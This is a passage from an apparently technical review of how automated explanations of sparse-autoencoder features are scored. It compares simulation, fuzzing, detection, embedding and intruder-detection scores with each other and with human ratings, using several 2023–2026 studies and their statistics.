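r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The second term is at most η, which is usually small for a feature that fires on few tokens.

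Suppose a test set has 100 activating passages of 32 tokens, each with one active token, and 100 non-activating passages. A simulator that correctly identifies the activating passages but predicts the same value for every token within a passage would get a simulation score of only 0.13, although identifying the passages is enough for a perfect detection score. With four equally active tokens per activating passage, its simulation score would be 0.26.

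Real scores show the same imbalance. Chen had Jev simulate 49 GPT-2 features on passages that were about half activating and half random. The average score was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from within passages and only 0.045 from between them.

### EleutherAI's earlier comparison

In its 2024 post, EleutherAI averaged each explanation's detection and fuzzing scores and found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with simulation. Paulo and colleagues' later Pearson correlations imply a similar value for the same average, about 0.64, assuming that the two scores vary by similar amounts. Fuzzing alone reached 0.74, so adding detection lowers the correlation with simulation.

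The two studies differ more on how detection relates to fuzzing. EleutherAI found no correlation between the two scores for explanations written from randomly sampled examples, while the later study found a correlation of 0.73. The most likely reason is the choice of incorrect fuzzing items. EleutherAI used activating passages with incorrect markings, whereas the later study seems to have used non-activating passages for both tests, so a scorer could often reject the same passages on topic alone. This shared test material may explain some of the 0.73 correlation.

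### A stronger simulator

A weak simulator can make a cheaper score look bad even when the score is good. Paulo and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator, and all four correlations rose.

| Correlation with simulation | Llama 70b as simulator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.31 | 0.38 |
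| Embedding | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.02 | 0.10 |

So some of the disagreement in the larger comparison probably comes from using Llama. The correlations with Llama were lower on these 100 features than on the full 800, and Paulo and colleagues expect Claude to give higher figures on the full set too. If the gains were the same size there, the correlation would reach about 0.81 for fuzzing and 0.51 for detection, which would still leave a large gap between them.

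Less random error in the simulator should raise every correlation by the same proportion. Fuzzing's correlation rose by 9%, and the same increase would take detection only to 0.34 and leave surprisal at 0.02. Instead, all four correlations rose by 0.06 to 0.08. Claude may be better at using the contextual information in an explanation, which would help the context-based scores most in relative terms. But the evidence for this is weak. With 100 features, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.10, and all four gains depend on the same set of Claude simulations.

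The size of a simulation score depends even more on the simulator. On the 400 OpenAI neurons where Chen compared Jev (0.197) with GPT-4 (0.160), the same explanations averaged only 0.125 with Llama 3.1 8b as the simulator. The Llama average fell to 0.068 when Chen had the model rate one token at a time on Jev's scale instead of using the all-at-once read-out. A lower average may not change how the explanations rank, but it is hard to say which of these four numbers is the "real" simulation score.

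*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* raises a more serious doubt about whether simulation scores are even consistent. For each feature, the researchers drew five random sets of ten passages from the 100 that activated it most strongly, then explained and scored the feature again for each set. One feature got nearly identical explanations from all five sets. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

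They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. In the two models they tested, it was about zero for simulation, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing, all of which are poor.

This is weaker evidence against simulation than it looks, for two reasons. First, the simulation prompt calls for one number per passage, not one per token. Second, the average simulation score across roughly 240 features in the smaller model varied from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. Independent sampling for each feature should move that average by only a few hundredths, so something else probably changed between draws. The simulation scores in Paulo and colleagues' comparison must be much more repeatable, because scores that were nearly all noise could not have reached a correlation of 0.75 with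 fuzzing.

### Four features on which the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues describe four features that each score very differently on two tests. They chose these features because the scores disagreed, so the examples show how the scores can differ but not how often.

The first explanation begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" and mentions a formal or descriptive tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature fires on "is needed" in a sentence about the software Magento and on "is" in a sentence about correct syntax. The fuzzing scorer recognised the marked words as linking verbs. The detection scorer rejected both passages and accepted others where the feature did not fire, including one containing "is better in the long run".

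The explanation correctly describes the kind of word involved, and the fuzzing score reflects this. But the explanation doesn't separate the uses of "is" that activate the feature from all the others, so its detection score is no better than chance. The detection score is the better guide for predicting when the feature will fire.

The second feature's explanation is about web addresses with query parameters, the part of a link that requests specific data. It scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only requires classifying whether the marked text belongs to a link, while simulation requires predicting which part of the link activates the feature, which the explanation doesn't specify.

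Suppose each activating passage contains a 20-token link with one active token, and the simulator gives the whole link the same value. With 100 such passages of 32 tokens and 100 passages without links, the correlation between simulated and real activations would be 0.19. An explanation can therefore identify every activating passage and still score this low. The low score correctly reflects that the explanation is imprecise about tokens, but the explanation would still be useful to a reader who wants to know what sort of text activates the feature.

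The third case is the "plus" feature from earlier, which scored 0.73 on simulation and 0.43 on embedding. Embedding is the wrong test for a feature with no topic. But the simulation score may be a little too high. In the phrase "plus installation and construction costs", the simulator correctly predicted that only "plus" would be active. A person who read that the feature responds to conjunctions would probably expect it to fire on "and" too.

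The last explanation, about words of movement, scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. In one passage, the feature fired within the phrase "to close down", but the simulator chose "waited" and a different "to". The explanation fits the subject matter, as the embedding score suggests, but it doesn't identify the right words, which is a real failure for an explanation about particular kinds of words. Someone could use it to find passages where the feature is likely to fire, but not to understand what the feature responds to within them.

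### Agreement on averages

Researchers often compare average scores, where disagreements about single features matter less. Paulo and colleagues' median scores for four explainers show how much this helps. The simulation scores and the human explanations cover only 100 features.

| Explainer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
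| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

All four scores rank the smallest model last, so any of them would have identified a clearly worse explainer. Human explanations score clearly higher than the models' on simulation, but only slightly differently from the two larger models' on fuzzing and detection. A researcher who used only fuzzing and detection would conclude that the larger models explain features about as well as people do. One possible reason is that extra detail soon stops raising the fuzzing score. Once an explanation mentions "web addresses", naming the exact part of the address adds almost nothing to the score.

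Comparisons between SAEs can also depend on which score is used. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a standard SAE beat a newer design, Matryoshka, by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, but the two differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. The problems with that paper's simulation scores apply to this comparison too.

### Does low agreement count against a cheap score?

Agreement with simulation matters if a score is meant to replace simulation or measure the same thing. Fuzzing agrees with simulation reasonably well. Their correlation of 0.75 is good enough to rank a large set of explanations or filter out the worst ones, but the web-address feature shows that it isn't good enough to predict the simulation score of an individual explanation.

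Paulo and colleagues wanted surprisal to reward both the token and the context, but its correlation of 0.15 with simulation suggests that it mostly misses the token. They think a better set-up could improve it.

Detection's 0.44 correlation with simulation is much less of a problem, because detection was never meant to locate the token. If a researcher wants to know which documents will activate a feature, detection measures that more directly than simulation does, so the gap is no reason to distrust it. Embedding correlates with detection at 0.71 and is best seen as a low-compute substitute for detection, not for simulation.

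High agreement with simulation doesn't prove that a score is right either, because both can miss the same flaw. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a set of annotations in which 101 features have the same explanation, "plural nouns". If the test passages are random, such an explanation could score well on simulation, fuzzing and detection without distinguishing the 101 features. The paper proposes comparing each feature's passages with passages that activate the features most similar to it, and argues that a useful explanation should score highly on this test and on all the existing ones.

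That standard is sensible for an explanation that claims to describe both the token and the context, but too strict for one only meant to help people find relevant passages. In both cases, researchers should report fuzzing and detection scores separately. The linking-verb explanation would average 0.67 across the two, which makes it look mediocre and hides that it gets the kind of word right and the context wrong.

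## How closely do the scores match human ratings?

Of the five scores that Paulo and colleagues compared, fuzzing matched human ratings best, simulation and detection were slightly behind, and surprisal and embedding did much worse. Other researchers gave people and a language model the same task and counted how often the two agreed. The agreement is usually good, but most of these tasks differ from scoring an explanation in some important way.

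### One set of ratings for five scores

Paulo and colleagues showed people an explanation and a passage and asked them to choose one of four grades, similar to those of Templeton and colleagues:

- **1:** the explanation isn't related to the text.
- **2:** it is vaguely related to the text.
- **3:** it is incomplete, but what it describes is present in the text.
- **4:** it describes the tokens on which the feature fires.

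Each explanation's human rating is the average of its grades over at least five passages. People graded 81 explanations on a total of 700 passages, or about nine per explanation. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with these ratings. The last column estimates how often two explanations would rank in the same order by score and by human rating, assuming both have roughly bell-shaped distributions.

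| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 | 61% |

The intervals come from the Fisher transformation, which converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. With n explanations, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.113 for n = 81. For fuzzing, z is 0.848 and its interval runs from 0.626 to 1.070, which converts back to correlations of 0.56 to 0.79. The true intervals are slightly wider, because the formula is for Pearson correlations.

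The order of the top three scores is unresolved. All five scores cover the same 81 explanations, so checking whether their intervals overlap isn't a proper test. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, accounts for the shared explanations. It also needs the correlations between the scores, which are available from the larger comparison of 800 explanations. The test gives a p-value of about 0.12 for fuzzing against simulation and 0.10 for fuzzing against detection, so either gap could be due to chance. Researchers would need about 260 explanations for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between fuzzing and simulation.

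The gap between the top three and the bottom two is much more reliable, with a p-value of about 0.03 or less for every pair.

Simulation takes more compute, but there is no sign that it agrees better with human ratings. By the same calculation, simulation's true correlation with the ratings could exceed fuzzing's by at most about 0.02. It could exceed detection's by as much as 0.18, so the case for replacing simulation with detection alone is weaker.

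Simulation and detection seem to capture different parts of what people look for. Each correlates at about 0.6 with the human ratings, but only 0.44 with the other. If these figures hold for the 81 explanations, an equally weighted average of the two would correlate at about 0.70 with the ratings, roughly the same as fuzzing alone. Averaging fuzzing with either of them would leave its correlation at 0.69, so combining scores wouldn't match the ratings any better than fuzzing alone.

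Even the highest of these correlations is too low for judging a single explanation by its score. If an explanation's fuzzing score is one standard deviation above average, there is about a one-in-six chance that people would rate it below average.

Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to separate bad explanations from good ones before refining the bad ones. The human ratings give this only modest support. Discarding the half of the explanations with the lowest embedding scores would remove about 61% of those that people rated in the bottom half, compared with 50% for choosing at random and 75% for using fuzzing scores. Embedding takes so little compute that this may still be worthwhile, but only if losing many good explanations doesn't matter.

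### Ranking methods instead of explanations

To compare explainers, researchers need a score that agrees with people about averages, which is easier. OpenAI's early check with contractors suggested that scores can do this, and *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) provides more detail. It compares five ways of showing a GPT-2 XL neuron's activating text to the explainer. OpenAI's original format lists every token with its activation, while the others show ordinary text and mark or list the strongly activating tokens.

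Five of the researchers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. Each rated one neuron from each of the model's 48 layers, for a total of 240 evaluations. They also scored the formats by simulation and by a text-similarity measure that compares each new explanation with the one GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, for neurons that OpenAI's method had explained fairly well.

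| Format | Human rating | Simulation score | Similarity to OpenAI's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, then a list of activating tokens | 4.31 | 0.293 | 0.879 |
| Marked text, then the list | 4.20 | 0.283 | 0.878 |
| Marked text only | 4.05 | 0.260 | 0.870 |
| Marked text, then the list with activations | 3.84 | 0.279 | 0.867 |
| Original | 3.49 | 0.242 | 0.837 |

Simulation scores put the five formats in almost the same order as human ratings, with one pair swapped (a Spearman correlation of 0.9). Text similarity gives exactly the human order. Five formats is a small sample, but a random ranking would match the human order at least as well as simulation does only about 4% of the time.

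When GPT-4 wrote the explanations, the average ratings ranged only from 4.27 to 4.40, and Lee and colleagues found no reliable differences between formats in either the ratings or the simulation scores. That is also a form of agreement between the two measures. But every format was tested with the same kind of neurons and raters, so these results don't show that a high simulation score means a good explanation. The text-similarity measure also needs a trusted explanation to compare with, which researchers don't have for a new feature.

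### Why raw agreement can mislead

Two kinds of disagreement can lower the correlations with human ratings. The scorer and the human raters judge different things, and they may also disagree when given the same task. Researchers can measure the second kind separately by giving people the scorer's task and counting how often their answers match the scorer's.

This count, the raw agreement, can be high even when the two judges accept few of the same passages as fitting an explanation. Suppose both judges rate the same 100 passages. The table compares a case where each judge accepts 10 passages with one where each accepts 50.

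| | Each judge accepts 10 | Each judge accepts 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 2 | 42 |
| Only one accepts | 16 | 16 |
| Both reject | 82 | 42 |
| Raw agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |

In the first case, the judges agree on only two of the passages that either accepted. Their raw agreement is still 84%, because both reject nearly everything. Two judges who each accepted 10% of the passages at random would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time.

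**Cohen's kappa** corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge says yes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the second case, p_o is 0.84 and p_e is 0.5, so kappa is 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

### People and models on the same passages

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest raw agreement. Three annotators recruited from a university worked through 30 features of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2b. For each feature, an annotator read activating passages with the activating words highlighted, wrote an explanation of up to 30 words, and picked which of 15 new passages should activate the feature. The automated pipeline did the same, with GPT-5-mini as the scorer.

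The three annotators made 450 predictions each, which matched GPT-5-mini's 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, so they disagreed with the model on only 10, 15 and 11 passages. Agreement is probably not this high just because positives are rare. In the example that Jin and colleagues print, for a feature about round shapes, about five of the 15 test passages mention a round shape. If that proportion is typical, chance agreement is about 56% and kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.94.

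The correlations between the annotators' scores and the model's were lower, at 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. Correlations can be this low despite 97% agreement because a few disagreements have a large effect when features have similar scores. A feature's score is the accuracy over its 15 passages, so one different answer can change it by 0.067. The model's average score was about 0.92 for these kinds of SAE, which leaves little room for features to differ. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.06, a dozen scattered disagreements are enough to bring the correlation down to about 0.75. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 30 features, and the 95% interval for the lowest runs from about 0.35 to 0.81.

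This agreement is harder to interpret because the annotators wrote their own explanations and never judged the model's. A person and a model can make the same predictions after reading the same activating passages, even if the model's written explanation is poor, because the person doesn't use it. The study is therefore good evidence that people and models both recognise patterns in these features, but weaker evidence that people would apply a given explanation as GPT-5-mini does.

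In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested that more directly. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Each explanation describes which tokens the router sends to one expert. Two people and a model read the same explanation and passage, and each judged, yes or no, whether the passage fitted the explanation. The test covered 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts.

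| | Two people | A person and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 81% | 86% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The people agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the model. The difference between the two kappas isn't reliable, because each varied by about 0.15 when Lasy and colleagues resampled the data. The figures imply that the judges would have agreed a little over 60% of the time by chance, so the raw percentages overstate their consistency.

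Of the same-task studies, this one is the closest to detection and fuzzing, because everyone judged an explanation that someone else had written. But the explanations were unusually hard to apply. One covers injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. People would probably agree more often about a short explanation of one SAE feature. The study also shows only that the model's answers agree with people's on average, since 150 passages spread over 25 experts are too few to check the score of any one explanation.

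*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared grades instead. Its system explains what activates an SAE feature, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might activate on words about cats and promote words such as "cute" and "lovely". A model grades the connection from 1 to 5, and 4 or more is a pass.

Two of the researchers graded 40 features without seeing the model's grades or each other's. The model's grades had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with theirs, and the researchers' grades had a correlation of 0.87 with each other. The model agreed with the first researcher on whether 38 of the 40 features passed, and with the second on 37. The researchers agreed with each other on 37, with a kappa of 0.83. If the model passed features about as often as they did, its kappas would be about 0.88 and 0.83.

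These correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary features. Liu and colleagues deliberately included features with low, middle and high grades, and a wider spread usually raises a correlation. When they had a second model regrade the features from their main experiment, the two models' grades correlated at only 0.65. The first model is unlikely to agree with people much better than it agrees with another strong model. The researchers were also judging a connection between input and output, which none of the five scores measures.

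### A model that accepted too much

Agreement was much weaker in Zhang, Wang and Su's *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026). They looked for SAE features that could change a model's apparent personality, for example by making it sound more outgoing. They generated text with each of 723 candidate features at several strengths. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a large open model, and three psychologists then separately judged whether the text stayed coherent and shifted along the personality trait as expected. The psychologists discussed their disagreements and settled on a joint answer.

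| | Psychologists kept | Psychologists rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept | 103 | 183 |
| Model rejected | 35 | 402 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the model kept 75% of the features that the psychologists kept, and conclude that models are useful assistants but still need human oversight. The 75% overstates the agreement, because a model that kept every candidate would reach 100%. This model kept 286 features, more than twice the psychologists' 138, and the psychologists rejected 64% of those 286. Raw agreement was 70%, but 56% would be expected by chance, so kappa was only about 0.31.

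The task was clear enough that the psychologists often agreed before their discussion. Their average Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.74.

None of this involved scoring explanations, so it isn't direct evidence against detection or fuzzing. Those tests also have some protection against a lenient scorer, because they include non-activating passages with known answers, and a scorer that accepts too much loses accuracy on them. Rubric ratings of activating text have no such protection, because a lenient model gives every explanation a higher grade. A researcher who relies on rubric ratings should therefore have people check a sample, including some explanations that the model rated highly.

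### Intruder detection

People and models agree more closely when the task doesn't involve an explanation at all. The best example is **intruder detection**, the odd-one-out test from *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. It has four steps:

1. Choose one tenth of the feature's activation range and draw four activating passages from it.
2. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one.
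3. Mark the activating tokens in the four passages and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder.
4. Ask the judge for the number of the intruder, and repeat with passages from other parts of the range.

The feature's score is the judge's accuracy, and guessing gives 20%. A high score means that the activating passages share something a reader can see, even if no one can describe it.

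The paper's two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with theirs (95% interval about 0.76 to 0.91).

That correlation is probably close to the highest possible with this data. People saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. A score of 65% from 15 sets has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so even a perfect judge would not match the human scores exactly.

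The other models matched people nearly as well as Claude did, except for the smallest. The Pearson correlation with human scores was 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini Flash 2.0, 0.78 for QwQ 32b, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70b and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8b. Llama 3.1 8b found the intruder only 27% of the time, so it could barely do the task. People also tended to find the intruder more often than Claude did, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for people to notice.

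In a smaller check on 40 features, the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlated at 0.86 with one researcher's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person saw only three to five sets per feature, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.69 may be due to chance. Still, it shows why one person's judgement is an unreliable standard.

The 0.85 for intruder detection and the 0.69 for fuzzing aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that intruder detection is the better score. People and Claude did the same task for intruder detection, whereas Paulo and colleagues compared fuzzing with a different task. Intruder detection also tests the feature rather than the explanation. It could help a researcher interpret a low fuzzing score, because a feature with a high intruder score has a visible pattern that the explainer probably missed.

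The paper also tested example embedding scoring, which uses less compute. An encoder with only 22 million parameters is used to score whether a new activating passage is more similar to other activating passages than to non-activating ones, and whether the reverse is true for a new non-activating passage. The correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. The encoder can't interpret the marks around the activating tokens, and the method, like embedding scoring for explanations, isn't very sensitive to single tokens. These limitations probably help to explain why both methods match human judgement poorly.

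### An earlier test with images

Similarity scores can match human judgement much better than this. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, studied units in vision models, using example images instead of written explanations. In earlier experiments, people had seen images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chosen which of two new images would activate it more.

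Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the person with a formula:

p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

Δ₊ measures how much more similar the new image that strongly activates the unit is to the strongly activating examples than to the weakly activating ones. Δ₋ is the same quantity for the other new image. The function σ turns the difference Δ₊ − Δ₋ into a probability of answering correctly, and α sets how quickly that probability rises as the difference grows. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 pairs of images.

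The researchers compared this score with human results for 767 units from nine models, with about 30 participants per unit. The correlation was 0.80 for individual units, close to the 0.82 they estimated even a perfect score could reach given random variation in the human answers. When scores were averaged for each model, the Pearson correlation was 0.98, since errors on single units mostly cancel out. There is no similar estimate of the ceiling for the ratings of the 81 explanations, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap between fuzzing's 0.69 and a perfect 1 comes from noise in the ratings.

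One likely reason for the difference from example embeddings is that the image similarity measure was fine-tuned on human judgements of which images look alike, whereas the text encoder was an off-the-shelf model. A text encoder trained on human judgements about marked tokens might also do better, although the image task is easier to begin with because it uses very strong and very weak activations.

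Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict how well people would do on units that no one had tested. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these units in each of two models, then recruited 236 online participants. People did best on the highest-scoring units, worst on the lowest-scoring ones, and in between on randomly chosen ones.

Researchers could test explanation scores in the same way, by choosing explanations with high and low fuzzing scores and asking new raters to grade them without seeing the scores. They should also include explanations on which fuzzing and detection disagree, because telling the best explanations from the worst is the easier task.

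## Are human ratings a sound standard for checking a score?

Human ratings are a good standard for what an explanation means to a reader, but a weaker one for whether it is accurate, mainly because raters usually see only text on which the feature fires. Better study designs can fix most of the problems, but researchers rarely use such designs to check scores.

### The case for asking people

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* calls human evaluation the "gold standard" and holds that model judges are valid only insofar as their judgements correlate strongly with people's. The argument is that researchers want explanations to help them understand a network, so an explanation fails if it helps a model predict activations but means nothing to a person. Atkinson and Feucht call this possibility "steganography", and no automatic score on its own can rule it out.

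An explanation is accurate if the passages that fit it are the ones that activate the feature. People are the authority on which passages fit, because an explanation means what its readers take it to mean. They have no special knowledge of which passages activate the feature, but researchers can measure that directly in the network. A rater who says that an explanation looks right is guessing how the feature behaves on all the text that the study didn't show.

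### Raters who see only activating text

In perhaps the most common kind of human study, raters see the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the explanation describes them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that this score measures only recall, so raters can't penalise an explanation for also covering inputs that don't activate the unit.

This can mislead a researcher who uses ratings to choose between scores. In the first "stop" example, such raters would give 1.0 to both the correct and broad explanations, and 0.6 to the narrow one. Across the three explanations, these ratings have a correlation of 1 with balanced accuracy on random non-activating text, but −0.11 with balanced accuracy on other uses of "stop". A researcher who chose the score that agreed better with the ratings would choose the one based on random text, which can't distinguish the broad explanation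 from the correct one.

This probably affects the main human comparison of detection, fuzzing and simulation. Paulo and colleagues' ratings give the top grade to an explanation that describes the tokens on which the feature fires, a criterion that can only be applied to activating text. Their correlations therefore mostly show how well each score tracks recall. A score could have done worse in that comparison because it caught overly broad explanations.

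Automatic scores often have the same blind spot, so agreement between people and a score doesn't reveal it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* took correct explanations, doubled the number of inputs they covered by adding random ones, and checked how often each metric fell by more than 0.001. Recall never fell. Balanced accuracy fell for 54% of the units, AUROC for 59%, and correlation with top-and-random sampling for 60%. Correlation over uniformly sampled inputs fell for 99.9%.

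This again happens because features rarely fire. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of passages, doubling the explanation's coverage lowers balanced accuracy only from 1 to 0.9995, but it lowers the correlation from 1 to about 0.71.

The same researchers also tested the metrics without human ratings, using units whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They measured how consistently each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, where random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect metric scores 1. Full correlation scored 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, AUROC 0.77, recall 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Balanced accuracy probably did fairly well because most of the incorrect explanations described unrelated concepts, and these are easier to reject than explanations that are slightly too broad.

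People can notice that an explanation is too broad if they look beyond the text it was written from. For instance, Leo Gao was the first to notice that the explanations were overly broad, according to OpenAI's list of contributions. So the recall problem comes from what raters see in studies, and researchers can change that.

### Rating the whole range of inputs

*Beyond Top Activations* is the most careful attempt to do so, although it uses images instead of text. The activations come from the network, and people judge only whether each image fits the explanation. The target is the Pearson correlation, over all inputs, between the neuron's activation on an image and the probability that the image fits the explanation. An explanation that is too broad scores lower because people judge that it fits many images that don't activate the neuron.

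Having people label the whole test set is expensive, at about $600 per explanation for three people to label all 50,000 images. A small random sample doesn't work either, because it may contain no images that fit the explanation. If one image in 1,000 fits, a sample of 180 will contain none about 84% of the time.

The researchers instead use importance sampling, which means drawing the informative images more often and then correcting for it. The ideal is to draw each image in proportion to the size of its contribution to the correlation, |(a − ā)(c − c̄)|. Nobody knows c before the study, so SigLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier, supplies a rough estimate. The sampling rule is:

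q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x)

The uniform distribution p gives every image the same chance, while q is the distribution the images are actually drawn from. Each rating gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), so an image that is 50 times as likely to appear under q as under p counts one-fiftieth as much. The 0.2 caps the weight at 5. The method needs about one-thirteenth as many images for the same accuracy.

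How much the method helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. In simulations with 180 images and no rating errors, the estimated correlation was off by an average of 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. For concepts that SigLIP barely recognised, both methods were off by about 27%. A version for text would need a model that can recognise the concept in a passage, and the hard cases for explanations are often those that a model gets wrong.

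### What rating errors do

In a comparison with known class labels across ten neurons, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made errors on about 23% of images. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated 13% from five neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard".

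A 23% error rate makes human labels very unreliable for rare concepts. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 images fit an explanation, and one worker labels each image. Workers would correctly accept 385 of the 500 but wrongly accept about 11,400 of the other 49,500. Even a perfect explanation of an on-or-off neuron would get a correlation of only 0.13.

Averaging several ratings helps, but it treats a "yes" as equally convincing for common and rare concepts. The researchers use Bayes' rule instead:

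P(fits | ratings) = P(ratings | fits) P(fits) / [P(ratings | fits) P(fits) + P(ratings | doesn't fit) P(doesn't fit)]

With a 23% error rate and a prior chance of 5% that an image fits, three "yes" answers out of three give a probability of 66%, while two out of three give 15%. A majority vote would count the image as a definite match in both cases. The prior can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP's estimate is 50%, two "yes" answers out of three raise it to 77%.

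This method cuts the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together with importance sampling, it lowers the total cost for 1,000 explanations about 40-fold, from around $90,000 to $2,160. The final study used 180 images and three raters for each explanation, compared with 90 images and two raters in the 2025 version.

### How explanation methods rank

The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers and compared five ways of writing explanations. The correlations in the table are averages over both classifiers. The last column comes from a separate automatic evaluation, which covered more neurons for most of the methods.

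| Method | How it produces an explanation | People, with SigLIP as the prior | People, with a fixed prior | SigLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits a concept to the whole activation range | 0.213 | 0.114 | 0.269 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches the neuron to a concept with an image-and-text model | 0.146 | 0.098 | 0.188 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label with the best AUROC | 0.132 | 0.081 | 0.161 |
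| MAIA | Has a language-model agent run experiments on images | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the strongest images | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.129 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole activation range. They suggest the two language-model methods did poorly because they focus on the strongest activations, which makes their explanations too narrow, and because their explanations vary more in quality. A study that showed only top images would have hidden this narrowness.

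The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. The method learned its concepts from SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP as the prior may favour it. With the fixed prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect wasn't statistically significant in either classifier (p = 0.06 and 0.43), and the order of the bottom three methods changed. The researchers got similar results with SigLIP 2 as the prior, but SigLIP 2 is a newer version of the same model, so this is a weak independent check.

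A better check used the explanations to find neurons that could recognise new classes of image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the chosen neurons had an average AUROC of 0.79 for Linear Explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. These results support the human ranking without relying on anyone's opinion, although Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect nearly tied on a set of images of places.

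The study also gives a reason to doubt that people are always the better judges. Measured against known labels, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 crowd judgements per explanation. The researchers recommend automatic evaluation when fewer than 100 judgements are available, a combination of people and SigLIP for 100 to 1,000, and people alone above that. Those thresholds are for ordinary objects in photographs, which SigLIP recognises well, and may be quite different for text. The researchers also expect language-model methods to do better on SAE features, whose strongest examples are more representative, so the ranking may change too.

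### How noise limits a correlation

Noisy ratings also lower the correlation between people and an automatic score. The standard attenuation formula is:

r_observed = r_true × √(R_score × R_rating)

R is a measure's reliability, the share of its variation that would recur if researchers repeated the measurement with new passages and raters. Since the true correlation, r_true, can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed √(R_score × R_rating), except through sampling error.

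If a score has a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.6, the highest correlation we could expect to observe between them is √0.54 = 0.73. Fuzzing's observed correlation of 0.69 would then imply a true correlation of 0.94. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 instead, the ceiling would be 0.85 and the true correlation 0.81. Without an estimate of the ratings' reliability, an observed correlation of 0.69 could mean that the score is nearly perfect or only fairly good.

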